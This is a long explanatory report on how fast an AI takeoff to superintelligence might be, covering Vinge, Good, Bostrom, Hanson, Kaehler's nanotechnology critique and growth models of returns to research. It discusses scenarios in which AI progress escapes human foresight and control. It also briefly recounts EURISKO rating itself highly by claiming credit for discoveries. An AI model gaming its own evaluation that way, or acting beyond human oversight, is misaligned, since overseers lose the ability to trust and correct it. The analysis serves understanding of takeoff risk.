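# Slow and fast AI takeoff: could a twenty-year transition still be a singularity?

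## What Vinge meant by the singularity, and what counts as fast

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress and events move beyond what people can understand or control. Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard, or fast, takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, while a soft, or slow, takeoff lasts years or decades. Either would end in superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses people in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, used a stricter definition, under which the system must drastically outperform the best living humans "in every way", including wisdom and social skills.

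Many people who reject the singularity are objecting to its speed. They don't believe a new machine could remake the world in two weeks, because real technologies take years to build, test and correct. If they are right and the transition to superintelligence takes about twenty years, whether it would still be a singularity depends on whether speed is essential to the idea or only part of one version of it.

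### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, only faster. The mechanism that later writers attached to the word came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them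 how to keep it under control.

Good's premises are about what each machine can design. They don't specify how long a design takes or how large each improvement is. If the improvements shrink quickly enough from one machine to the next, machine intelligence levels off and there is no explosion.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted both men and added a claim about how fast the change would come. The essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, opens by predicting that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end "shortly after". Vinge saw four routes. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together do the same. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably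 call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification and thought them probably easier than pure AI, because people would be extending a mind that already works. He later allowed that amplification might be slow to develop and still turn explosive once it arrived.

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that progress would speed up once such minds existed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, which has to try out every variation in the real world. People can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. They could also use that speed to create still more intelligent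 minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". The analogy gives some reason to expect a large change of pace but no estimate of its size, and faster simulation helps only as far as the simulation matches the world.

The size of the change would also depend on the kind of mind that arrived. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman". At a million times human speed, such a mind would live through about nineteen thousand years in one week of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. Vinge illustrated this with a dog's mind, which could run very fast for a thousand years of its own time and probably still not produce a single human insight. The distinction affects how long a takeoff lasts. Bostrom observed in a footnote that the external world would appear a million times slower to a mind a million times faster than ours, so a weakly superhuman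 engineer might spend most of those nineteen thousand years waiting for experiments to finish. A strongly superhuman engineer might need fewer experiments, but Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like.

The end of the essay's opening part did the most to make the singularity sound like a sudden event. Vinge wrote that it would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution because it involves an intellectual runaway. The trigger, he added, might surprise even the researchers, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", and answered that he had only analogies, naming the rise of humankind, and that the world would be in the "Post-Human era". A few paragraphs earlier, he had written of all the old rules going "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and had cited a Greg Bear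 story in which the major changes take hours.

Vinge stated these expectations cautiously, and in the same essay he described a long approach to the singularity with visible symptoms. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work. Radical ideas had once taken decades to enter the culture, but it seemed to Vinge that they already took only about eighteen months. A reader in 1993 could reasonably have concluded that change would be gradual at first and then sudden.

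### Three scales of speed

In slides for a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) asked how long "the transition through the Singularity" would take, and defined two cases. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may dispute when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, which he considered much worse, it takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. He counted both as ways of passing through the singularity, so a twenty-year transition would be a soft takeoff and could still be a singularity in his sense.

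Vinge's definitions leave a gap between four days and a matter of years. Bostrom filled it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asks how long it will take to get from human-level machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent machine, as the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes it. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Twenty years is at the short end of slow. Bostrom also defined the crossover, the point after which most of the input to further growth in machine intelligence comes from the AI itself. A twenty-year takeoff with its crossover in year two would be a very different experience from one with its crossover in year nineteen, though both count as slow.

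In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces, rather than on machine intelligence. A takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. At 3 percent growth a year, roughly the recent rate, output doubles in about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff by this test would involve growth far outside modern experience.

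A twenty-year transition can count as slow or fast under this test. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent a year and the growth rate itself rises by about 19 percent every year, reaching 100 percent around year twenty. Output completes a four-year doubling in year twelve, about eight years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. Now suppose output grows at 3 percent a year for nineteen years, while AI improves in laboratories with little effect outside them, and then doubles in the twentieth. This transition also takes twenty years, but the takeoff is fast because no four-year doubling is completed before the one-year doubling.

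Disputes about speed often confuse three questions: when the transition starts, how long it lasts, and whether it jumps. Vinge's thirty years was an estimate of when it would start, as was the "twenty" in his remark that he would sometimes be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". His "month or two" referred to what happens after the start. Someone can expect the transition to start soon and last a long time, or to start in a century and finish within days.

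The length of a takeoff also doesn't determine whether it includes jumps. A smooth takeoff can finish in an hour, and a twenty-year transition can include one year in which ability leaps. Some jumps may be only apparent. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) formalizes a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts far below it and grows linearly, as *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time. People are much better at distinguishing levels of ability near their own than levels below it, so the machine's apparent intelligence grows more like *e*^(*a* + *bt*). It seems to stand still for a long time and then quickly passes the narrow human range, even though its actual progress is steady. Public shock at what AI can suddenly do is therefore weak evidence of a hard takeoff.

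### The 1998 exchange

Five years after the essay, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. An open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for technological optimists.

Bostrom, one of the thirteen, found three separate claims in the word: verticality (progress becomes so rapid that its curve looks vertical), superintelligence, and unpredictability. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, people should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom wanted to drop unpredictability from the definition, arguing that anyone who believed nothing could be known about the world after the singularity would have no reason to try to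 steer toward a good version of it.

In his replies, Vinge dropped speed from the definition of the singularity. He called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He did not think anything would become infinite, and he regretted that the word "singularity" implied otherwise. He kept two claims, neither of which specifies a speed: that creating superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Later in the discussion, he sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He still thought the transition would be extremely fast.

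Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, focused on that forecast. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI might well appear and transform the world over the next billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that it would appear within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that. Vinge had supported this only with the evolutionary analogy, which Hanson took to mean that faster processors bring faster progress. The historical record fits that claim badly. Progress accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century processors became enormously faster with little change in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking for their speed to noticeably affect progress. His reply leaves Vinge's forecast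 possible but adds no evidence for it. The transformation "within a few years" that Hanson found so radical is also a soft takeoff under the definitions Vinge gave in 2005.

When Vinge restated his two claims, Hanson conceded defeat but complained that, on that reading, the singularity meant little more than big changes once superhumans exist. He added that this left Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing outside the concept, where Vinge did not have to defend them. The complaint is fair, because a twenty-year transition meets Vinge's definition, but so would one of two days or two centuries. An observer would therefore learn very little from finding that a given case qualified.

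Vinge did not tighten the definition later. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes the singularity as creating, or becoming, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and again specifies no speed. Sandberg counted nine meanings in use by 2009. He grouped the main ones into accelerating change, a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, credited Bostrom with that grouping, and treated speed as a separate question about any of them. Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the core claims of the three schools support each other but that their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, if progress follows a curve smooth enough to extrapolate for a century, it is hard to also claim that nobody can predict the future.

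### Three features to test for

A useful test has to be stricter than Vinge's two claims without defining a singularity as fast. The test used here is whether three features occur together. The combination is called "singularity dynamics" in this report, a term coined here and not taken from Vinge or his critics.

The first feature is that superhuman intelligence drives progress. Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity and expected that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If people still choose the problems and supply the main ideas, with AI as their tool, this feature is absent, however rich they become. Bostrom's crossover is a reasonable marker of when it arrives.

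Second, each gain shortens the wait for the next. This adds a claim about timing to Good's loop, and it rules out steady exponential growth, in which every doubling takes as long as the last. The whole transition can still be of any length. If each generation of machines takes half as long to design as the one before, an infinite sequence of generations takes exactly twice as long as its first step. A first step of one week therefore gives a two-week transition, and a first step of ten years gives a twenty-year one. In the twenty-year case, the first five steps take more than nineteen years, and all the rest fit into the last seven and a half months. Physical limits would stop any real sequence well before its end, but a transition that is slow as a whole could still finish very fast.

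Third, people can no longer foresee or direct the result. This feature combines the runaway "beyond any hope of control" in Vinge's 1993 essay with the less understandable progress in his 1998 replies. It is present when even well-informed people cannot anticipate events closely enough to correct them. Ordinary surprise is not enough. Hardly anyone in 1990 foresaw what the internet would do, yet governments could still regulate it and companies could still withdraw products that went wrong. This feature is the hardest of the three to measure. Twenty years might also affect it the most, because a slow transition gives people time to notice and correct a mistake, if it shows early enough.

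## Kaehler's engineering case against a two-week revolution

Ted Kaehler, a programmer who had helped develop the Smalltalk language at Xerox, argued in 1996 that no technology could transform the world in two weeks. His chapter, "In-Vivo Nanoscope and the 'Two-Week Revolution'", appeared in *Nanotechnology*, a collection B. C. Crandall edited for MIT Press. Kaehler was writing about assemblers, not AI. An assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds things atom by atom, including copies of itself. The two-week revolution is the idea that the first working assembler would transform the world within two weeks.

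Kaehler's argument bears on Vinge's because both men asked what happens just after a decisive invention. A superhuman machine or a first assembler would make further inventions much easier. Kaehler asked how long people would need to turn that ability into things that work.

### The backlog of designs

Kaehler traced the idea to Gregory, Miller and King, in 1980. It starts from assemblers' ability to copy themselves, which would make manufacturing extremely fast. If each copy took an hour, one machine would become about a trillion in forty hours. The only limit on what people could make would then be what they had designed. They could design products on computers during the years before the first assembler worked, and release the whole backlog on the day it did.

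Design-ahead means designing products before the machine that could build and test them exists. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) argued for it in *Engines of Creation*, the book that brought nanotechnology to a wide public. He began by distinguishing engineering from science. Nobody can predict the content of a future scientific discovery, because anyone who could would already have made it. But an engineer designing a suspension bridge doesn't need to know the exact stress in a cable, or the exact stress that would break it, as long as the first is safely below the second. Designers can therefore trade performance for certainty. Drexler thought engineers who left enough margin for error, and prepared alternatives in case some designs failed, could use simulated molecules to develop many systems "that will work when first built".

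His historical example was Leonardo da Vinci, who designed ball bearings some three hundred years before anyone could make parts good enough to use them. Leonardo understood geometry and leverage, so his designs for slow-moving machines were sound. His flying machines could never have worked, because he had no science of aerodynamics. Drexler argued that molecular engineers are in the position Leonardo was in when he designed slow-moving machines. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, and atoms are identical and ready-made, which removes the problem of inaccurate parts.

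Drexler also thought that competition would make design-ahead hard to avoid. Companies and countries that saw assemblers coming would plan what to make before they arrived. Years of quiet work might then "erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness". This prediction is vaguer than two weeks but relies on the same mechanism.

Predictions of a rapid revolution continued after Kaehler's reply. In *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Porter (1997) told the Extropians list that putting together complete assembler designs at the component level should be "incredibly easy", and that someone might build a simple assembler by 2005 or even 2000. After that, everything would go "haywire", first politically and psychologically, then physically and economically, over "months or just weeks".

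### Kaehler's objections

Kaehler countered the argument from a backlog of designs with the learning curve, the tendency of costs and failure rates to fall as people gain experience making something. Early versions of most products are expensive and unreliable, and their makers improve them by producing more and finding out what goes wrong. Untried designs don't provide that experience, so the owners of the first working assembler would start at the bottom of the curve no matter how many designs they had.

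Drexler pointed out that engineers run so many experiments because bulk materials behave unpredictably. No one can say in advance how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, since tiny cracks weaken the metal and details of processing affect the cracks. An assembler would avoid this problem by putting every atom in its place. Kaehler replied with the example of software. Computers already copy programs perfectly, but the programs still have bugs because the mistakes are in the design. Similarly, if a pump's design made it jam, an assembler's perfect copies would jam too.

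Kaehler counted errors in the building process as a further source of failure, since early assemblers would make mistakes. Drexler imagined an advanced assembler of about a million atoms. If the machine building it misplaced one atom in a million at random, only about 37 percent of the copies would have no misplaced atoms. Not every misplaced atom would make a copy fail, but when a new product did fail, its engineers would have to work out whether the design or the assembly was at fault, which might take several more trials.

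If failures are certain, much depends on how quickly people can try again. Kaehler's example was the *Gossamer Condor*, the pedal-powered aircraft with which Paul MacCready's team won the Kremer Prize in 1977, after it had gone unclaimed for eighteen years. The *Condor* was flimsy, made of aluminium tubing, wire and plastic film, but the team could repair or alter it quickly after a crash, whereas rivals with beautifully finished aircraft could lose months. The example counts against the backlog, because MacCready got ahead through flying rather than drawing, but not against rapid progress once assemblers exist. A machine that could build a new prototype in minutes would give engineers the fastest turnaround they had ever had.

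Kaehler also compared design-ahead with trying to design all the software for personal computers in 1950. A few computers were running, and a good mathematician could have written a correct sorting routine on paper, but nobody had watched an office worker use a screen. The first spreadsheet for personal computers came out in 1979, when people had the machines and could discover what they wanted from them. Drexler noted that few mathematicians and engineers studied what computation could do until computers existed. He took this as a failure of foresight that others could avoid. His observation fits Kaehler's view at least as well, since there may have been little to learn until the machines existed.

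The comparison with 1950 is more convincing for some products than for others. Someone may be able to calculate decades ahead whether a molecular bearing will turn, because that is a question of physics, but whether a new household device is worth having depends on what people do with it. A revolution that transformed the world would need both kinds of product, and the backlog would be least reliable for products that had to fit into people's lives.

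Kaehler concluded that development after the first assembler would run "at human speeds".

### Designs that worked the first time

Engineers sometimes get a large and unfamiliar thing right at the first attempt, as the Manhattan Project did with its gas-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant enriched uranium by pumping a corrosive gas through porous barriers in thousands of stages, and nobody had run the process on anything like that scale before. A molecular engineer with a good simulator might do better than those wartime engineers did with slide rules.

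But the stages at Oak Ridge were largely repetitions of one another, and the plant didn't need a second attempt because researchers had already spent years on unsuccessful versions of the barrier, its most difficult component, before they had one that worked well enough. The plant is good evidence that engineers can scale up a tested part without testing the whole, but much weaker evidence about a backlog in which every part is new.

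Chip design is a closer parallel. Trial batches of chips are slow and expensive to make, so designers simulate a circuit thoroughly before ordering a batch, and a complicated chip can work on delivery. As early as 1986, Drexler described "silicon compilers", programs that turned a specification into a detailed, manufacturable design with little or no human help. Designers also follow design rules, which specify, for example, how narrow a wire may be and how close it may run to the next. They build from modules, which are reusable blocks of circuitry. Someone who follows the rules and uses proven modules can design a working chip without understanding the factory in detail.

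Rules and modules could make design-ahead far more productive, since engineers would have to test only a limited set of parts and the ways of joining them. But chip engineers learned such rules, including how narrow a wire could be, by making chips, many of which failed. No such record would exist for the first assembler. Its designers could guess at cautious rules from theory, as Drexler proposed, but they would find out whether the rules were cautious enough only when they began to build.

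Drexler's most striking example of success in simulation was EURISKO, a program that invented and revised its own rules of thumb. In 1981 the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller TCS, a naval war game with two hundred pages of design rules. Lenat gave EURISKO the rules, and it ran all night, fighting simulated battles and keeping the designs that did best. In the morning he weeded out the poor ones. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the result. The other contestants laughed at the strange-looking fleet, but it won every round, even though nobody connected with the program had played the game before and there were no practice rounds.

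Design-ahead worked here as its advocates hope, because the tournament's rules covered everything that could happen to a fleet, and a simulator that followed them left nothing out. There was no complete set of rules for how EURISKO itself would behave, and Lenat had to debug it by watching it run. One of its rules of thumb reached the highest possible rating by giving itself part of the credit for every valuable discovery, and he had to add other rules to get rid of ones like it.

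Nanotechnology has itself been a long test of design-ahead. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that further study had led him to abandon the tiny replicating assemblers of the original 1986 book as "needlessly complex and inefficient". By 1992 he preferred desktop-sized factories. Products designed for the assemblers might therefore have needed redesigning within six years, before anyone had built anything. But Drexler found the problem by analysis, without a failed prototype, which is how design-ahead is supposed to work.

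Other engineers continued the design work on paper. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle (2004), reported that most estimates put the first assembler one to four decades away, and argued that having a feasible design ready could shorten the wait considerably. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* calculated failure rates, costs and the time needed to get from a single fabricator to a full factory. Researchers still disagreed about whether the machines were possible at all. In an exchange published in a chemists' magazine and introduced by Baum (*Nanotechnology*, 2003), the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley rejected Drexler's account of machines that put molecules together one at a time.

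A committee of the US National Research Council examined Drexler's calculations in 2006. According to Drexler, who welcomed the committee's report, it concluded that quantities such as error rates, operating speed and energy efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. That is close to Kaehler's position. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, so it is still unknown how much of the backlog would have worked.

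### How many tests fit into two weeks

Suppose, purely for illustration, that getting from the first assembler to products that transform the world takes a thousand rounds of building, testing and correcting a design, and that each round depends on the result of the one before. The total time then depends on how long each round takes.

| Length of one test cycle | Time for 1,000 successive cycles |
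|---|---|
| One week | About 19 years |
| One day | About 2.7 years |
| One hour | About six weeks |
| Twenty minutes | About two weeks |

A two-week revolution therefore needs either very short cycles or very few of them. Drexler's estimates come close to the last row. He expected that replicating assemblers would build experimental apparatus the size of a living cell in "only minutes", and that molecular manipulators would perform a million motions a second. If testing were as quick as building, a thousand cycles could fit into two weeks. But this assumes mature assemblers and debugged design software, which are among the things the thousand cycles are meant to produce.

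Some tests are also slow no matter how quickly engineers can build. Bending a part ten million times takes nearly four months at one bend a second. A faster machine could bend it a hundred times a second and finish in a little over a day, provided that the extra speed didn't heat the part or change how it failed. It is harder to speed up the test of a medical device that has to last five years in a human body. Engineers can look for early signs of trouble, but they have to know which signs predict later failure, and at some point someone has to wait to find out.

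Drexler also suggested running "a million ordinary experiments at once". This helps a great deal when the experiments are independent, since a team with a thousand candidate materials can test them all in one cycle instead of a thousand. It helps less when one fault hides another. If an engine won't start, the team has to fix the starter before it can find out what breaks at full power, however many identical test stands it has. The time saved by parallel testing therefore depends on how many of the thousand rounds have to follow one another, and neither Kaehler's examples nor Drexler's show how many do.

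The calculation so far lumps thinking and testing together. To separate them, let *N* be the number of successive cycles, *d* the time that human designers spend thinking in each, *p* the time that physical building and testing take, and *s* the speed of the designers relative to people. The total is then

*T* = *N* × (*d*/*s* + *p*)

If a one-week cycle consists of four days of thought and three of building and testing, a thousand cycles take human designers (*s* = 1) the same nineteen years as before. Designers ten thousand times faster would cut the four days of thought to about 35 seconds, but the three days of building and testing would remain, so the total would still be a little over eight years. Making the designers a million times faster would cut only a few more hours from the total. To finish in two weeks at three days per test, they would have to get everything right in four attempts.

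### Where the human speeds come in

Kaehler's examples make a strong case against the instant release of untested designs. But his conclusion that development would run "at human speeds" also assumes that people do the designing. That assumption was reasonable in a chapter about assemblers, but it does not hold in Vinge's scenario.

Drexler had already removed it in 1986. He imagined a brain-like computer the size of a coffee mug, a million times faster than a human brain, that used fifteen megawatts of power and needed three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year. Drexler accepted that experiments would slow such systems down, but "not so much as one might expect", because they would experiment only when it was quicker or cheaper than calculating, or when they lacked basic knowledge. Vinge likewise argued that simulation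 can replace trials in the world. In the formula, faster thought raises *s* and better simulation lowers *N*. If simulation replaced nine out of ten physical tests in the example above, the total would fall from about eight years to about ten months.

More recent advocates of a fast transition also allow for some physical testing. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, estimates that machine superintelligences running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, but would still need some time for physical tests and experiments. At that speed, a week of human thought takes about a minute, so the length of the transition depends on how many experiments are left and how long they last.

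A simulator cannot provide facts that nobody has measured. Programmers build it from the results of earlier experiments, and it is least reliable where a new design goes beyond them. Exact calculation is not a general solution, because the work of simulating quantum behaviour exactly on ordinary computers can grow exponentially with the number of particles. Simulators therefore have to approximate, and someone has to check the approximations against real matter. Engineers also can't look up in the laws of physics how customers, patients and opponents will react to a new product. A superhuman designer might predict these reactions better than we can, but nobody has shown how much better.

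Drexler's distinction between science and engineering also limits how far the two-week revolution applies to AI. He was confident that engineers could design assemblers in advance because they already knew the basic laws. He wrote that programming genuine AI would need "new science", which put it "beyond firm projection". He thought engineers could get around this by copying the brain's structure without understanding it, but a backlog of finished designs is much less plausible for minds than for bearings.

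In other respects, AI is a better candidate for a sudden transition than assemblers were. Software doesn't need a factory, so a program that rewrites another program can build the new version almost at once and start testing it within seconds. Its cycles might therefore be much shorter than those of any hardware. Much of the trial and error could also come before the takeoff. Vinge expected in 1993 that writing the software for a machine as capable as a person would involve "lots of false starts". AI researchers can test every weaker system on the way to a superhuman one, whereas nobody can test an assembler's products until there is an assembler. Kaehler's remark about bugs still applies, since AI is software and the errors are in the design.

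### The same dispute on the Extropians list

In September 1996, two months after the paperback of Kaehler's book came out, members of the Extropians list had much the same argument without mentioning him. Peter McCluskey wrote that expecting the first assemblers to be easily programmed, general-purpose devices was as silly as expecting the first computer to run Smalltalk. (Smalltalk was Kaehler's language, but this seems to be a coincidence.) Chemical stability would limit what anyone could build, and people would need a lot of trial and error to learn to handle those limits.

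Clemmensen (1996), replying in the thread "The Singularity and Nanotechnology", accepted that the first assembler would not be very capable. But he argued that trial and error would go much faster than it had with computers, because an assembler could help to build its successor, whereas the first computer was no use in making the second. This is the best short answer to Kaehler's argument, though it is only partly right. Assemblers would cut the time needed to build each new version, but not necessarily the time needed to find out what was wrong with it. Computers also came to help make their successors. By 1986 designers were using them to lay out new chips, and computing then progressed quickly, but over decades rather than in two weeks.

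In a message that Artym (1996) quoted in the same thread, another participant, Crosby, drew on experience with software to recommend incremental development and complained about "grand-scheme" and "master-plan" projects. A backlog of untested designs for an entire civilization would be a master plan on a much larger scale.

The question came up again in 1998, this time in a thread on getting from human-level to superhuman AI. One contributor argued that growth comes mainly from accumulating many small improvements, and that people had learned the same thing from trying to write AI programs. Someone replied that the history of AI looked more like a few big wins "in a vast wasteland of useless failures", with each breakthrough opening the way to a series of gains until the next bottleneck. Both descriptions involve a great deal of trial and error, but they differ on whether it produces steady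 progress or occasional jumps. A twenty-year transition could include either.

### Twenty years as a test case

Kaehler argued against a two-week revolution but did not propose a twenty-year one, and rejecting two weeks leaves open two years, twenty or two hundred. When twenty years appears in the early nanotechnology literature, it usually isn't the length of the transition. According to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, Drexler said in 1994 that it was conservative to plan on twenty years if one was considering the benefits. He was referring to the wait for the technology to arrive.

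Some of Vinge's readers imagined a slower transition. In 1998 a participant in the "Human AI to superhuman" discussion described the enhancement of human intelligence as having "a relatively long takeoff time". Brown (1999), in *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, came closer to an estimate for AI. Brown thought that for a program that matched human ability and ran at human speed, improving itself into something far beyond us "could easily end up taking years, or even decades". If programmers took longer to write it, and it first ran on hardware a thousand times faster, the first round of improvement would take days. This is right if the work is all thought, since twenty years divided by a thousand is about a week. But Brown also noted that a program acquiring abilities in unfamiliar domains would need real-world experiments, which would not speed up as much.

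Popular accounts favoured the faster version. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, described a 1995 lecture in which Vinge imagined the arrival of human-level AI and asked what people would build five months after that, adding, "Or what does it build five months after that?" Vinge was making a rhetorical point rather than estimating the length of a design cycle. Even so, a slow, twenty-year transition would have room for 48 generations of machines if each took five months and the pace never increased.

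Twenty years is a useful case to test because a thousand weekly cycles would take about that long, even with superhuman designers, if building and testing alone filled each week. Superhuman intelligence could drive progress in such a transition, which is the first feature of singularity dynamics, but progress could still be slow because the machines would spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

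Whether it would have the second feature, in which each gain shortens the wait for the next, depends on whether the cycles get shorter. If the first takes a week and each later one takes 1 percent less time than the one before, a thousand cycles take less than two years, and the last takes under half a minute. But if no physical test can take less than a day, the cycles reach that limit after about 194 rounds, the other 806 take a day each, and the total is nearly four years. For most of that time, the cycles are no longer getting shorter. The acceleration can continue only if the designers learn more from each test than from the one before, or find a way to do without the test.

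## Growth models: how a slow start can end in a sudden rise

Growth can be slow for most of twenty years and still end in a sudden rise, without any change in the rule behind it. Let capability after *t* years be

*C* = 20/(20 − *t*)

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If capability doubles by year 10, again by year 15 and again by year 17.5, that date is the end of year 20. By contrast, a process that doubles every two years reaches 1,024 times its starting level in twenty years, but its doubling time stays the same.

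| Time | Hyperbolic growth | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Year 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Year 15 | 4 | 181 |
| Year 17.5 | 8 | 431 |
| Year 19 | 20 | 724 |
| Two weeks left | 522 | 1,010 |
| One day left | 7,305 | 1,023 |

The hyperbolic curve stays behind the other until about a week before the end. In year 10 it is growing at 10 percent a year and the other at 41 percent, so someone comparing them then would probably worry about the wrong one. If *C* were world output, the hyperbolic curve would also count as a slow takeoff on Christiano's test, because a four-year doubling ends in year 16, before the first one-year doubling begins in year 18.

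The rise is sudden because higher capability speeds up further growth. On the hyperbolic curve, the growth rate is always *C*/20, so it rises in proportion to capability, from 5 percent a year at the start to 100 percent when capability reaches 20. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, which is the second feature of singularity dynamics. Steady doubling lacks that feature, even though it produces far more growth for nearly the whole period.

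No real process follows the formula to its end, because nothing physical becomes infinite. In the best-known example, from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population estimates covering about two thousand years, and their formula reached infinity on 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then slowed, and on that date the population was a little over eight billion.

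If growth has a speed limit, whether the sudden rise still happens depends on how short the doublings can get. Suppose capability follows the twenty-year hyperbola, but no doubling can take less than a month. The limit takes effect after seven doublings, about eight weeks before the hyperbola would have reached infinity. From then on, capability doubles every month, or grows about four thousandfold a year. If no doubling can take less than two years, the limit takes effect in year 17.5, and the sudden rise never comes.

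### Hanson's objection and the returns to research

AI research might follow either curve, or slow down. Much depends on how fast the easy improvements run out, as Hanson objected to Vinge in 1998. He described an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 percent smarter. If each improvement is equally hard, the engineer finishes each one sooner than the last, and its intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 101 years if the first improvement takes a year. But if each improvement is 2 percent harder than the last, each takes about 1 percent longer.

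Hanson expected the task to get harder, since people look for the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and factory workers' productivity rises more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over a century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Hanson wrote that their design tasks also got harder, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not accelerated.

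Growth economists have a formula for this contest between better researchers and harder problems. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking it gets out of a given computer, and let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

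While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, *R* grows with *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ exceeds β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is larger. In the hyperbolic example, λ exceeds β by 1.

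Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*, or the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Eth and Davidson give an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that needs eighteen, it takes four and a half. Progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the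 formula reaches infinity after eight months. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

This model weakens Hanson's best example. Moore's law stayed steady while engineers got better tools and the industry spent increasing amounts on research, so the task must have become harder. But people were designing the chips, and the relevant comparison is between growth in output and growth in research effort. Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing power historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be too high, but they are far above 1, so a trend that was steady under human engineers could accelerate if the product did the engineering.

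### Estimates for AI software

The same comparison gives an estimate for software before AI has automated any research. If progress is steady, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made such estimates for several kinds of software, using the number of researchers in each field as its measure of effort. Eth and Davidson collected the central values:

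| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within limits | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |

For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson considered the most relevant of these to advanced AI, the 5th to 95th percentile range for *r* was 0.8 to 2.4. They thought the true value for AI might be higher, because these figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and many kinds of new ability. Accounting for each might double *r*. Their best guess was therefore between 1 and 4. For a world in which hardware stopped growing, they reduced it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that runs from a clear fizzle to a rapid explosion.

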